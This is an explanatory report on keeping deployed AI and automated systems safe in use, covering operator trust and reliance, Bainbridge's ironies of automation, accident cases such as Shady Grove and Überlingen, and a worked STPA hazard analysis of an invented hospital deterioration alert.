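# Keeping AI systems safe in use: operators' trust, connected systems and changing conditions

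## People, AI systems and the conditions they work in

Safety in use is the part of AI safety that deals with deployed systems, such as driver assistance on public roads, software that reads hospital scans, and tools that warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft. Developers test such systems before release and learn a good deal about how often the output is right, but much less about what will happen once a busy nurse has depended on the output for a year, another company's software supplies the system's data, or the patients differ from those in the test. People who work on safety in use find out who and what a system affects, test it together with its users, monitor it in service, investigate when something goes wrong, and then repair and retest it. They borrow heavily from older work on aircraft, trains and chemical plants, where automatic machinery caused the same kinds of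 problems decades before machine learning.

In this report, the developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use in its own organisation. The operator is the person who uses or supervises it in live work, such as a driver, a nurse or a controller. The conditions of use are the stated users, tasks, places and circumstances for which the developer tested the system. Vehicle engineers call them the operational design domain.

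### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S, running on its Autopilot feature, hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, acknowledged errors by both drivers. It also found that Tesla had not designed the automated control system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the car's design let a driver disengage from driving for long periods, against Tesla's own guidance. On that account, the crash could happen without any part failing, because the system was operating in a situation it was not designed to handle and the car did not ensure that the driver was watching.

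*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) retells the crash and builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the engineering field of system safety. Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A reliable part consistently meets its specification, but this is not sufficient because the specification can omit a case that matters for safety. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the twenty years before her 2012 book to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Reliability is also not necessary, because a system can survive a failing part if something else catches the failure in time. Dobbe advises expecting AI models to fail and scrutinising the safeguards around them.

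Harm can also build up through feedback between a model and its users. Dobbe's example is software that predicts criminal activity for the police. Even if engineers correct the model's output until it passes a statistical test of fairness, officers who use their discretion in a biased way will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Their arrest records then become training data for the next version. An engineer who inspects only the model will miss the fault, because much of it lies in how officers patrol.

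### Sociotechnical systems

The larger system that needs inspecting is usually called a sociotechnical system, a term that comes from research on British coal mining. After the Second World War, researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations studied why large new mining machines were not producing the gains that had seemed certain. Chen and Metcalf describe the case for readers in government in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. Miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel, and were paid by the weight of coal. The machines needed many men at once, which broke up the teams and pooled everyone's output into one figure, so no miner could see his own contribution. The discontent and slowdowns that followed cancelled the gains.

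In *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues date the idea of treating a production unit as one socio-technical system to the institute's first mining study, in 1951. A longer project followed. According to the Wellcome Collection's archive description, *National Coal Board (NCB)*, it ran for eight years, with interruptions, and examined the shift from "conventional" to "composite" working on the longwall, a long coal face that many men work together. The miners still worked the longwall, but their work was organised differently. Trist and his co-workers described self-regulating teams that shared equally in a common pay note. In *The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems*, Trist (1981) later applied the same analysis to the immediate work group, the whole organisation and society.

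Dobbe defines a sociotechnical AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, in which the artefact automates, supports or augments decisions. For most purposes, it is enough to say that such a system consists of people, machines, procedures and organisations whose joint behaviour determines the outcome. The word "sociotechnical" has become fashionable, and Chen and Metcalf complain that policy documents often leave it undefined, while some technologists use it to dismiss social difficulties as somebody else's job. The term is useful only if it adds to the list of things that someone must check. Chen and Metcalf also rightly insist that the wider analysis complements technical testing, since a hospital, for example, still needs to know how often its software is wrong.

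### Trust, reliance and four words for what operators do

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust in a machine from reliance on it, though people often use "trust" for both. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. The paper describes a sequence in which beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes intention, and intention shapes behaviour, but other factors also affect the result. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may distrust an alert but follow it because hospital rules require it. Surveys of trust therefore cannot replace records of what operators did.

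Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also use the term resolution for how closely trust follows differences in capability. A nurse who trusts an alert equally on a ward where it is usually right and on one where it is usually wrong has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average.

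In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted operators' behaviour with automation into four categories. In *use*, the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off, as when a driver sets cruise control on an empty motorway and cancels it in heavy rain.

*Misuse* means depending on automation where it is not good enough, and does not imply bad intent. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This kind of overreliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary.

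*Disuse* means neglecting automation that would have helped. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms usually cause disuse, and that many false alarms happen because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. An accident on the Washington Metrorail fits this definition closely. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), the operations control centre issued a notice in November 1995 that barred controllers from letting train operators drive manually except in emergencies. Controllers were to deal with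 bad weather by changing the automatic system's speed and acceleration settings. On January 6, 1996, snow began to fall shortly after nine in the evening, and trains started sliding past station platforms. One controller said that he asked his superintendent several times between 10:00 and 10:30 for permission to switch to manual operation, and that the superintendent refused each time. At about 10:40 a train failed to stop at Shady Grove, the end of the line, ran some 470 feet beyond the platform and struck an empty train standing on the same track, killing the moving train's operator.

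The NTSB attributed the probable cause to the transit authority's management and board. They had made automatic running standard in all weather without understanding its incompatibilities, kept staff from using their own judgement, and failed to enforce a ban on parking standby trains in the path of arriving ones. The mismatches the NTSB examined included the trains' braking performance and the design of the automatic control. The WMSC (2024), the commission that oversees Metrorail's safety, reported that Metrorail's draft plan for bringing back automatic running kept manual driving as the safest mode in low-adhesion conditions such as severe weather.

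### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the work that automation leaves to human operators. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

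Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent long enough as a monitor handles the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retain what they use and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Something is probably wrong with the process at that moment, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

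Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her deeper objection was that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so the person has no standard to judge by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer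 be controlled, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which almost never need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper is five pages long and mostly reasoning, supported by other people's studies, so it is better evidence of how the trouble arises than of how often it does. Some later accidents fit its account. In March 2018 a test vehicle that Uber had fitted with automated driving killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver, who was supposed to take over if needed, was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's role as the probable cause, but as Dobbe stresses, it also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for having no adequate means of countering their complacency. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study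 that found 26 automation-related accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. That count leaves out accidents that automation prevented, so it does not show whether the automation was worth having.

Endsley asks what changes when automation has learned its behaviour from data. She starts from what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over in time. Machine learning makes this worse in several ways. A learned model contains no readable rules, so users must guess its limits from experience, and an update can make their guesses wrong without their knowing. Flaws from the training data stay hidden from users and often from developers. People tend to start from the machine's recommendation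 and then look for support for it, so their check on the output is not independent. A system that answers in fluent prose leaves out the cues people normally use to judge how far to believe something, such as source, date or conflicting data.

She also argues that capable AI makes it harder for people to tell when they have lost track of the situation. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness of their surroundings, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported over-reliance. Her earlier analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people felt and how aware they were, so the drivers' reports are weak evidence of their actual awareness.

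One of the five ironies, that "artificial intelligence is still not that intelligent", is outdated. Endsley based it on ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, and models have improved greatly since. The other four do not depend on the AI being weak, and are supposed to get worse as it improves.

### An invented hospital alert

The hospital and figures in this example are invented. The hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 deteriorate, meaning they become dangerously ill on the ward. Software reads the patients' records and alerts nurses when it predicts deterioration. Over a year the results look like this.

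| | Patients who deteriorate | Patients who do not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 800 | 1,900 | 2,700 |
| Alert stays silent | 200 | 17,100 | 17,300 |
| All | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The alert catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and fires wrongly for 10% of those who do not. A nurse who receives the alerts sees only how often they are right, which is 800 times in 2,700, or about 30%. The rest send her to a patient who is not deteriorating. The cause is the one Parasuraman and Riley point to: because 19 patients in 20 never deteriorate, false alerts for a tenth of them outnumber the correct ones. If only 500 patients a year deteriorated and the software performed as before, it would give 400 correct alerts and 1,950 false ones, so about 17% would be right.

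Staff working without the alert find 600 of the 1,000 patients, 200 fewer than the alert flags. The number of patients the same software saves from being missed depends on how nurses respond to it, so it isn't necessarily 200. If nurses act on every alert and watch the patients it doesn't flag as carefully as before, they find at least 800, and as many as 1,000 if they spot everyone the alert misses. If they assume that patients without an alert are well, they find only 800. If false alarms lead them to ignore the alert altogether, they find 600, or fewer if answering alarms has left them less time for their rounds.

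### From design to withdrawal

A system's life can be divided into six stages. At each stage, the model, the operators, the connected systems and the surroundings can change. The table gives examples for the hospital.

| Stage | Model | Operators | Connected systems | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers choose what it predicts and from which data | The hospital decides who gets the alert and what they must do | Engineers choose which record and laboratory systems supply data | Developer and hospital write down the conditions of use |
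| Testing | Developers move the alarm threshold after poor results | A few willing nurses stand in for the whole staff | Stored data replace the live feed | Past patients stand in for future ones |
| Release | The hospital picks its own settings | Nurses form their first habits | Live data arrive late or incomplete | Wards that nobody tested start using it |
| Service | The developer sends updates | Trust shifts, shortcuts spread, skills fade, staff leave | Another supplier alters its software | Seasons, illnesses and the mix of patients change |
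| Repair and retesting | A fix for one error introduces another | Nurses must unlearn old habits | Links made for the old version no longer fit | The hospital widens or narrows the conditions of use |
| Withdrawal | It stops running | Nurses must find every patient unaided | Systems that used its output lose an input | Patients go on deteriorating |

Changes in different columns can combine, and checking only one column will not show the combined effect. The train overran at Shady Grove seven weeks after the notice restricting manual driving was issued and less than two hours after the snow began, and neither change had done such damage alone.

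Service is usually the longest stage of an AI system's life, and much of the change during it is unplanned. Dobbe notes that operators depart from written procedures for sensible reasons, such as lack of time or a better understanding of the work than the designer had. He also cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who concluded that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and that this migration is predictable enough to manage. Drift, a change after release in a model's inputs or in how they relate to correct outputs, can degrade performance even when the software is unchanged. When the developer changes the model, Endsley wants it tested with human users before each new deployment and operators trained on what is different.

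Withdrawing the alert may not restore the hospital's earlier performance. The figure of 600 patients found by unaided staff applies to nurses who are in practice at finding them. If Bainbridge is right that unused skills deteriorate, nurses who have relied on the alert for five years may find fewer. Unless the hospital measures their unaided performance while the alert is still in use, it will learn how many they find only after switching it off.

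## Mapping who and what can cause harm

Before switching on the alert, the hospital wants to know which changes in its staff, software and patients could lead to a death. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working this out in advance. Nancy Leveson, who argued that reliability alone does not make a system safe, developed it in the 2000s. Several groups have recently applied it to AI.

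STPA builds on Leveson's model of how accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Older models describe an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers who use these models look for parts that might break and put barriers between one failure and the next. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Somebody or something has to keep the system within certain limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether or not a part has broken.

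The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no part had broken. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. The sensors also gave false signals while the legs were unfolding. This behaviour was expected, but the software's requirements left it out, and the software stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

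An STPA has four steps. The analysts name what they want to prevent, draw who controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and write scenarios of how those actions could happen. They can start before the design is finished and go back to earlier steps as they learn more.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. It need not be an injury. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which covers a form of radiotherapy, lists damage to equipment and to the department's reputation as well as harm to patients and staff. For the hospital alert, two losses are enough:

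- L1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm that earlier treatment would have prevented.
- L2: A patient suffers harm from treatment they did not need.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. It has to be something that the system's designers or operators can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, but they can control whether the plant releases any, so the release is the hazard. The hospital has three:

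- H1: A deteriorating patient waits more than 30 minutes for a clinical review (L1).
- H2: A patient who is not deteriorating receives treatment for deterioration (L2).
- H3: Patients go without their scheduled observations (L1).

"Alert fails" and "nurse distracted" do not belong on the list of hazards because they are possible causes, and a patient can wait too long even if the software works and the nurse is paying attention. Leveson and Thomas also avoid the word "unsafe" when describing hazards, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means. They suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten.

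If the hazard is that a deteriorating patient waits more than 30 minutes for a clinical review, the corresponding constraint is that the review must happen within 30 minutes. If that constraint fails, a further one requires staff to find out that the patient has waited too long and send someone.

### Who controls what

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. Each controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sits above whatever it controls. Downward arrows show control actions, such as commands, procedures and settings, and upward arrows show feedback. Each controller has a process model, its stored or remembered picture of the thing it controls, and acts on that picture even when the picture is wrong.

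An arrow means only that a channel exists. For example, a hospital can issue a procedure that nobody follows, and the later steps examine how that might happen. The table below shows the hospital's control structure, with a column for feedback that would be useful but does not exist. The vendor developed the alert and sold it to the hospital.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it gets | Feedback it lacks |
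|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Nurses, and where the alert runs | Staffing, procedures, settings | Incident reports, yearly results | How often nurses check patients without an alert |
| Vendor | Alert software | Updates, alarm threshold | Complaints about false alerts | Patients the alert missed |
| Alert software | Which patients a nurse sees first | Alerts | Readings from the records system | Whether a nurse came |
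| Nurse | The patient's care | Reviews, extra observation, calls to a doctor | Readings, the patient's appearance | Whether the alert is running |

Drawing the structure can expose flaws before the main analysis begins. On this ward, a quiet screen looks the same whether every patient is well or the software has stopped. The vendor has even worse information, because nurses complain about false alerts but not about alerts that never came. A vendor that responds sensibly to those complaints will raise the alert threshold. Suppose the new threshold halves the false alerts to 950 a year and lowers the correct ones from 800 to 700. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 30% to 42% and complaints fall, but another 100 deteriorating patients a year depend on a nurse noticing them without an alert.

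### Four kinds of unsafe control action

The third step takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways:

1. The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
2. The controller gives it when it should not, or gives the wrong amount or kind.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

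The fourth applies only to actions that last for some time, such as braking or extra observation. The results for the hospital are as follows.

| Action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong timing or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts a nurse | No alert while a patient is deteriorating (H1) | Alert for a stable patient while others are due their observations (H3) | Alert two hours after a patient's readings turned abnormal (H1) | Alert leaves the screen while the patient still needs a review (H1) |
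| Nurse reviews a patient and adds observation or treatment | No review while the patient is deteriorating (H1) | Treatment for deterioration when the patient is stable (H2) | Review only after the drug round, while the patient is deteriorating (H1) | Extra observation ends while the patient is still deteriorating (H1) |
| Records system sends readings | No new readings while a patient's condition is changing (H1) | Another patient's readings (H1, H2) | Readings out of order, so that an old one counts as the latest (H1) | Last reading repeats after the monitor comes off (H1) |
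| Vendor changes the model or threshold | No change after the mix of patients has shifted (H1, H3) | Higher threshold on a ward where the alert already misses many patients (H1) | Update goes live before nurses have learned what is different (H1) | Temporary test setting stays on after the test (H1, H3) |

Every entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe. For example, ending extra observation is normal nursing and is unsafe only while the patient is still deteriorating. The context must describe the actual situation. The nurse's belief about that situation, or the software's representation of it, is a possible cause and belongs in the fourth step. Analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard, such as a doctor's daily round, might detect the deterioration, because STPA assumes the worst case.

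The records system gives other controllers information but no commands, so a strict STPA would also leave the system's errors to the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing control with feedback rarely changes the results, because the fourth step covers missing and late feedback anyway.

### From scenarios to a list of assumptions

A loss scenario explains why a controller would act unsafely, or why a correct action would have no effect. Four of the hospital's scenarios are:

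- The link to the laboratory stops working. The software goes on using yesterday's blood results, rates a deteriorating patient as stable and sends no alert.
- The software sends a correct alert to the phone of a nurse whose shift has ended.
- A nurse finds over several months that patients without an alert are nearly always well. She is right, since 17,100 of the 17,300 do not deteriorate, or about 99%. She shortens her rounds, and the other 200 wait.
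- The vendor raises the threshold in response to complaints.

A scenario is unfinished until it gives a cause that somebody can act on. In the *Handbook*'s main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage because the brake controller received no sign of touchdown. The analysts still have to ask why, because the possible causes need different fixes. The wheels may have slid on a wet runway without turning, or a sensor may have failed.

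Avoiding each scenario also depends on an assumption staying true. In the first, the assumption is that laboratory results keep arriving. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down each assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it is false, and naming the party responsible for the check.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why it is important to name who checks the assumptions behind a safety arrangement. Pilots could get instructions from both the air traffic controller and TCAS, a cockpit system that tells them how to avoid a nearby aircraft. The arrangement assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS if the instructions conflicted, and that airlines would train them to do so. For some time, the Swiss centre handling the flights had not kept two controllers on duty at night. The airline had not given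 the training for a long time either, and apparently either nobody had the job of checking or whoever had it did not do it.

The hospital's list might begin as follows.

| Assumption | Owner | Signal that it is false | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results reach the alert as soon as they are ready | Head of IT | A test message, sent every five minutes, does not arrive | Screens show that the alert is off, and nurses begin hourly rounds |
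| Every alert reaches a nurse on duty | Ward manager | Nobody acknowledges an alert within ten minutes | The alert goes to the nurse in charge |
| Nurses check patients without an alert every four hours | Director of nursing | A monthly sample of records shows missed checks | The ward manager restores the rounds and finds out why they lapsed |
| The vendor changes nothing without the hospital's agreement | Contract manager | The version or threshold differs from the one tested | The hospital returns to the tested version |
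| About one patient in 20 deteriorates | Clinical safety lead | The quarterly share leaves an agreed range | The hospital retests the alert |
| The alert runs only on adult wards | Clinical safety lead | The software's log names another ward | IT switches it off there |

The width of the agreed range is a statistical question. The response to a warning is easier to settle beforehand, because people under pressure to keep a system running tend to explain warnings away. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that had judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two explosions at the company's plants involved it. The engineers who designed the next plant still treated it as inert, and that plant also had a serious accident.

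A long list of checks is a burden, so the *Handbook* puts prevention by design first. If the software cannot start on a children's ward, nobody has to check its log for use there. Other assumptions need checking only after particular events, which the *Handbook* calls signposts. For the hospital, a change of laboratory supplier would be a signpost.

### Conditions of use

Together, a system's design assumptions define its conditions of use. The designers of TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, assumed that traffic would not exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles for the next 20 years. They also assumed that every aircraft carried a working transponder, the radio device that reports its identity and altitude. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without one, so its safety depends on a rule that keeps such aircraft out of the same airspace and on someone enforcing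 it.

For the hospital, the statement could read, "Nurses trained on the current version use the alert on adult wards where about one patient in 20 deteriorates, laboratory results arrive without delay, and staff still check every patient every four hours." Much of this describes the hospital, and the vendor does not know whether nurses have kept up their rounds. The hospital does not know which patients the vendor tested on, so the two have to write the statement together.

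The test results apply only under these conditions, because a smaller share of alerts is correct where deterioration is rarer. The statement should also record the alert's limits even when everything goes as planned. The alert misses 200 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate, and whoever approves its release has to accept these misses or provide another way of finding those patients.

### STPA applied to AI

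The published study closest to the hospital example is *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, by Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026). They studied clinicians working with software that suggests a diagnosis and explains its suggestion. They set aside bad data and errors in the algorithm to focus on how clinicians and the software interact. From five control actions, they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios.

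Some of their hazards break the *Handbook*'s rules. One describes a single person's mistake, that the clinician relies too heavily on the software, and the matching constraint forbids that mistake. A better hazard would be "A patient starts treatment on a wrong diagnosis that nobody has checked", because it leaves open whether the cause is the clinician's trust, the screen or a shortage of staff.

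One safeguard in their design is a score for how closely different methods of explaining the model's output agree. A low score is meant to make the clinician look more carefully. On 40 images of skin lesions, the areas that two of these methods highlighted overlapped by only 0.13 on average, where 1 is complete overlap. The researchers count anything up to 0.4 as low agreement. The scores varied little, so a warning set at 0.4 would appear on nearly every image, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. The researchers' example of a worryingly low score is 0.363, well above the average. A second pair of methods agreed more closely, at 0.70 on a different measure. Tests with clinicians are still to come.

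Other groups have applied STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looks for causes in the system in which the model runs and leaves the model's inner workings to other researchers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint is easy to write because it only restates a hazard as a requirement, but meeting it requires somebody to know what the model can actually do. That knowledge is another assumption that needs someone responsible for it and a signal to show when it no longer holds.

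The method is also harder to apply to trained models. In its fourth step, analysts look for flaws in a controller's decision rules, but a neural network has no written rules to read. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for controllers that learn from rewards which actions to take.

### Labour and completeness

STPA is a lot of work. The hospital's table of unsafe actions has 16 cells for a single alert, each cell can hold several entries, and each entry can have several scenarios. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, which uses STPA to study users' errors, warns that STPA involves more variables than traditional methods and needs adapting to each task. Leveson and Thomas claim the opposite in the *Handbook*. They say STPA has taken much less time and money than older methods, and in every comparison has found all the scenarios the others found and many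 more. But Leveson invented STPA, and as support they cite a set of presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

Independent comparisons are small. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS using STPA and two older methods. Fault tree analysis works down from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works up from the ways each part can fail. The three methods were about equally easy to understand and use. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. Its defenders say that practised analysts may be quicker and that an early STPA may save expensive redesign, but the experiment tested neither claim. It also counted requirements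 without showing which of them would have prevented an accident.

*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with three other systems methods on an imaginary workplace. STPA matched a benchmark analysis best overall, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled. A hospital should not assume that a second team, or the same team a month later, would produce the same list of risks.

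Several researchers would combine methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reports a comparison on automatic car brakes in which STPA and three other methods all had advantages and disadvantages. It also reports another group's advice to use STPA together with FMEA on ships. Using both seems right for the hospital too, because FMEA is suited to analysing what happens when a server fails and STPA to analysing what nurses do after a year of false alarms.

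Ensuring that the analysis is complete is a harder problem than the labour it requires. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this claim covers only the categories, and analysts can still miss a controller or a context. If the hospital forgets the agency that supplies its night nurses, it can fill every cell of its table and still miss the scenario in which an alert reaches someone who has never seen one. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can guarantee absolute completeness.

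### Probabilities and the alignment term

STPA also gives no probabilities. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* explains that FMEA teams, by contrast, score each possible failure for likelihood, ease of detection and severity. The teams use these scores to decide which failures to address first.

Leveson and Thomas reply that such figures are based on the assumption that failures occur at random in a stable pattern, which is not true of software or people. Engineers may also drop a cause from the analysis because its estimated probability is low. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

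This is a good reason to distrust an estimate made before release, but it does not help a hospital choose what to fix when it can afford only one repair this year. STPA allows ranking by severity, but that ranks a laboratory link that drops out for an hour a year equally with a ward that skips its rounds every night, because both lead to the same loss. Once the alert is running, the hospital can and should count how often each failure happens, and STPA can supply the list of things to count.

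A group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology wants the human and organisational side to appear in the risk calculation itself. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from the standard definition of risk as a set of triplets, each made up of an accident scenario $s_i$, its likelihood $f_i$ and its consequences $c_i$. They add a term for sociotechnical alignment, STA:

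$$R = \mathrm{STA} \times \{\langle s_i, f_i, c_i \rangle\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

STA is a number above 0 and no greater than 2. A value below 1 means that the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together well enough to reduce risk. A value of 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means that a poor fit increases risk. STA depends on three other values. The technical value covers matters such as how clearly the system's task and limits are explained, the human value covers operators' competence and trust, and the organisational value covers safety culture and training. STA falls below 1 only if all three are good.

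Flehmig and colleagues study the loading of liquid hydrogen, known as bunkering. An AI system predicts 200 seconds ahead whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration, which gives control room operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. In the usual calculation, the additions lower risk because the system misses fewer leaks. The researchers argue that the additions could also raise risk, because operators may not understand the monitor, their task becomes more complex, and they need a procedure for when the monitor and the AI system disagree.

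The warning is sound and matches what Bainbridge found in process plants, but the term adds little to it so far. The researchers never calculate STA for either design. They give no formula for combining the three values, leave open whether the three should count equally, and acknowledge that the case does not validate the idea. The multiplication sign stands only for "interaction", since multiplying a set of triplets by a number has no obvious meaning.

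If STA instead scales the likelihood of harm, the hospital could set it to 1 for the case where nurses act on every alert but find no other deteriorating patients, and so miss 200 a year. If nurses ignore the alerts and find 600 patients themselves, they miss 400, and STA has to be 2, the top of the scale. If false alarms have also cut into their rounds and they find only 550, they miss 450, and STA would have to be 2.25, which the scale does not allow. The hospital would need counts of missed patients to work out any of these values, and it could use those counts to correct the likelihoods directly. The researchers accept that the ordinary equation can already include these influences, but they are concerned that analysts overlook them. Scoring the three values from surveys and audits would avoid this circularity only if different assessors gave the same system similar scores and systems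 with worse scores went on to have more accidents. Until someone has shown both, the three headings are more useful to the hospital as questions to ask about each scenario than as a number.

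## Testing the connections between separately built systems

The hospital's laboratory computer, patient records, deterioration alert and nurses' phones each came from a different company. Each company tested its own product, and each product works. But getting an alert to a nurse depends on all four products and on the staff rota, which the phones use to identify who is on duty, and nobody has yet tested the five together.

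Ordinary breakdowns alone would be a problem. If each of the five systems is right 99% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all five are right together $0.99^5$ of the time, or about 95%. About 39 of the year's 800 correct alerts would then never reach the right nurse. This estimate leaves out failures in which no system breaks down, which are harder to find because every supplier's own tests pass.

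### How working parts fail together

Two systems can each follow their specifications and still fail when connected because they use different units for the same measurement. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, and one milligram per decilitre equals about 88 micromoles per litre. A result of 3 milligrams per decilitre is a sign of serious kidney trouble. If the alert software treats that 3 as micromoles per litre, the value is far below normal, and the software does not flag a kidney problem.

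Data can also arrive late or stop arriving, and if a blood result has no timestamp, nothing shows that it is old. Staff may also be wrong about which mode a system is in. For example, the alert software might have a training setting that sends no alerts to the phones. If someone forgets to switch it back after a lesson, the ward could take the lack of alerts to mean that the patients are well.

When a fault lies in the connection between two systems, sometimes neither supplier takes responsibility for it. Suppose a message from a hospital's laboratory system never reaches its records system. The laboratory supplier sees in its log that the message was sent, the records supplier sees no error in its log because nothing arrived, and both companies close the complaint. A hazard analysis such as STPA can list cases like this in advance, but the hospital needs tests to learn which of them happen.

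### Normal accidents and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents of this kind however well people run them. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and he classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other fast and in a fixed order, and nobody can easily pause the process or work around a missing part.

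A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident because he thought it followed from the system's structure, not because he thought it was frequent.

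He also saw a dilemma for managers of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. People on the spot need the freedom to work out what is happening because the system is complex, but they also need to carry out orders at once because it is tightly coupled. He doubted that an organisation could do both. Adding safety devices does not solve this problem either, since each device adds new connections.

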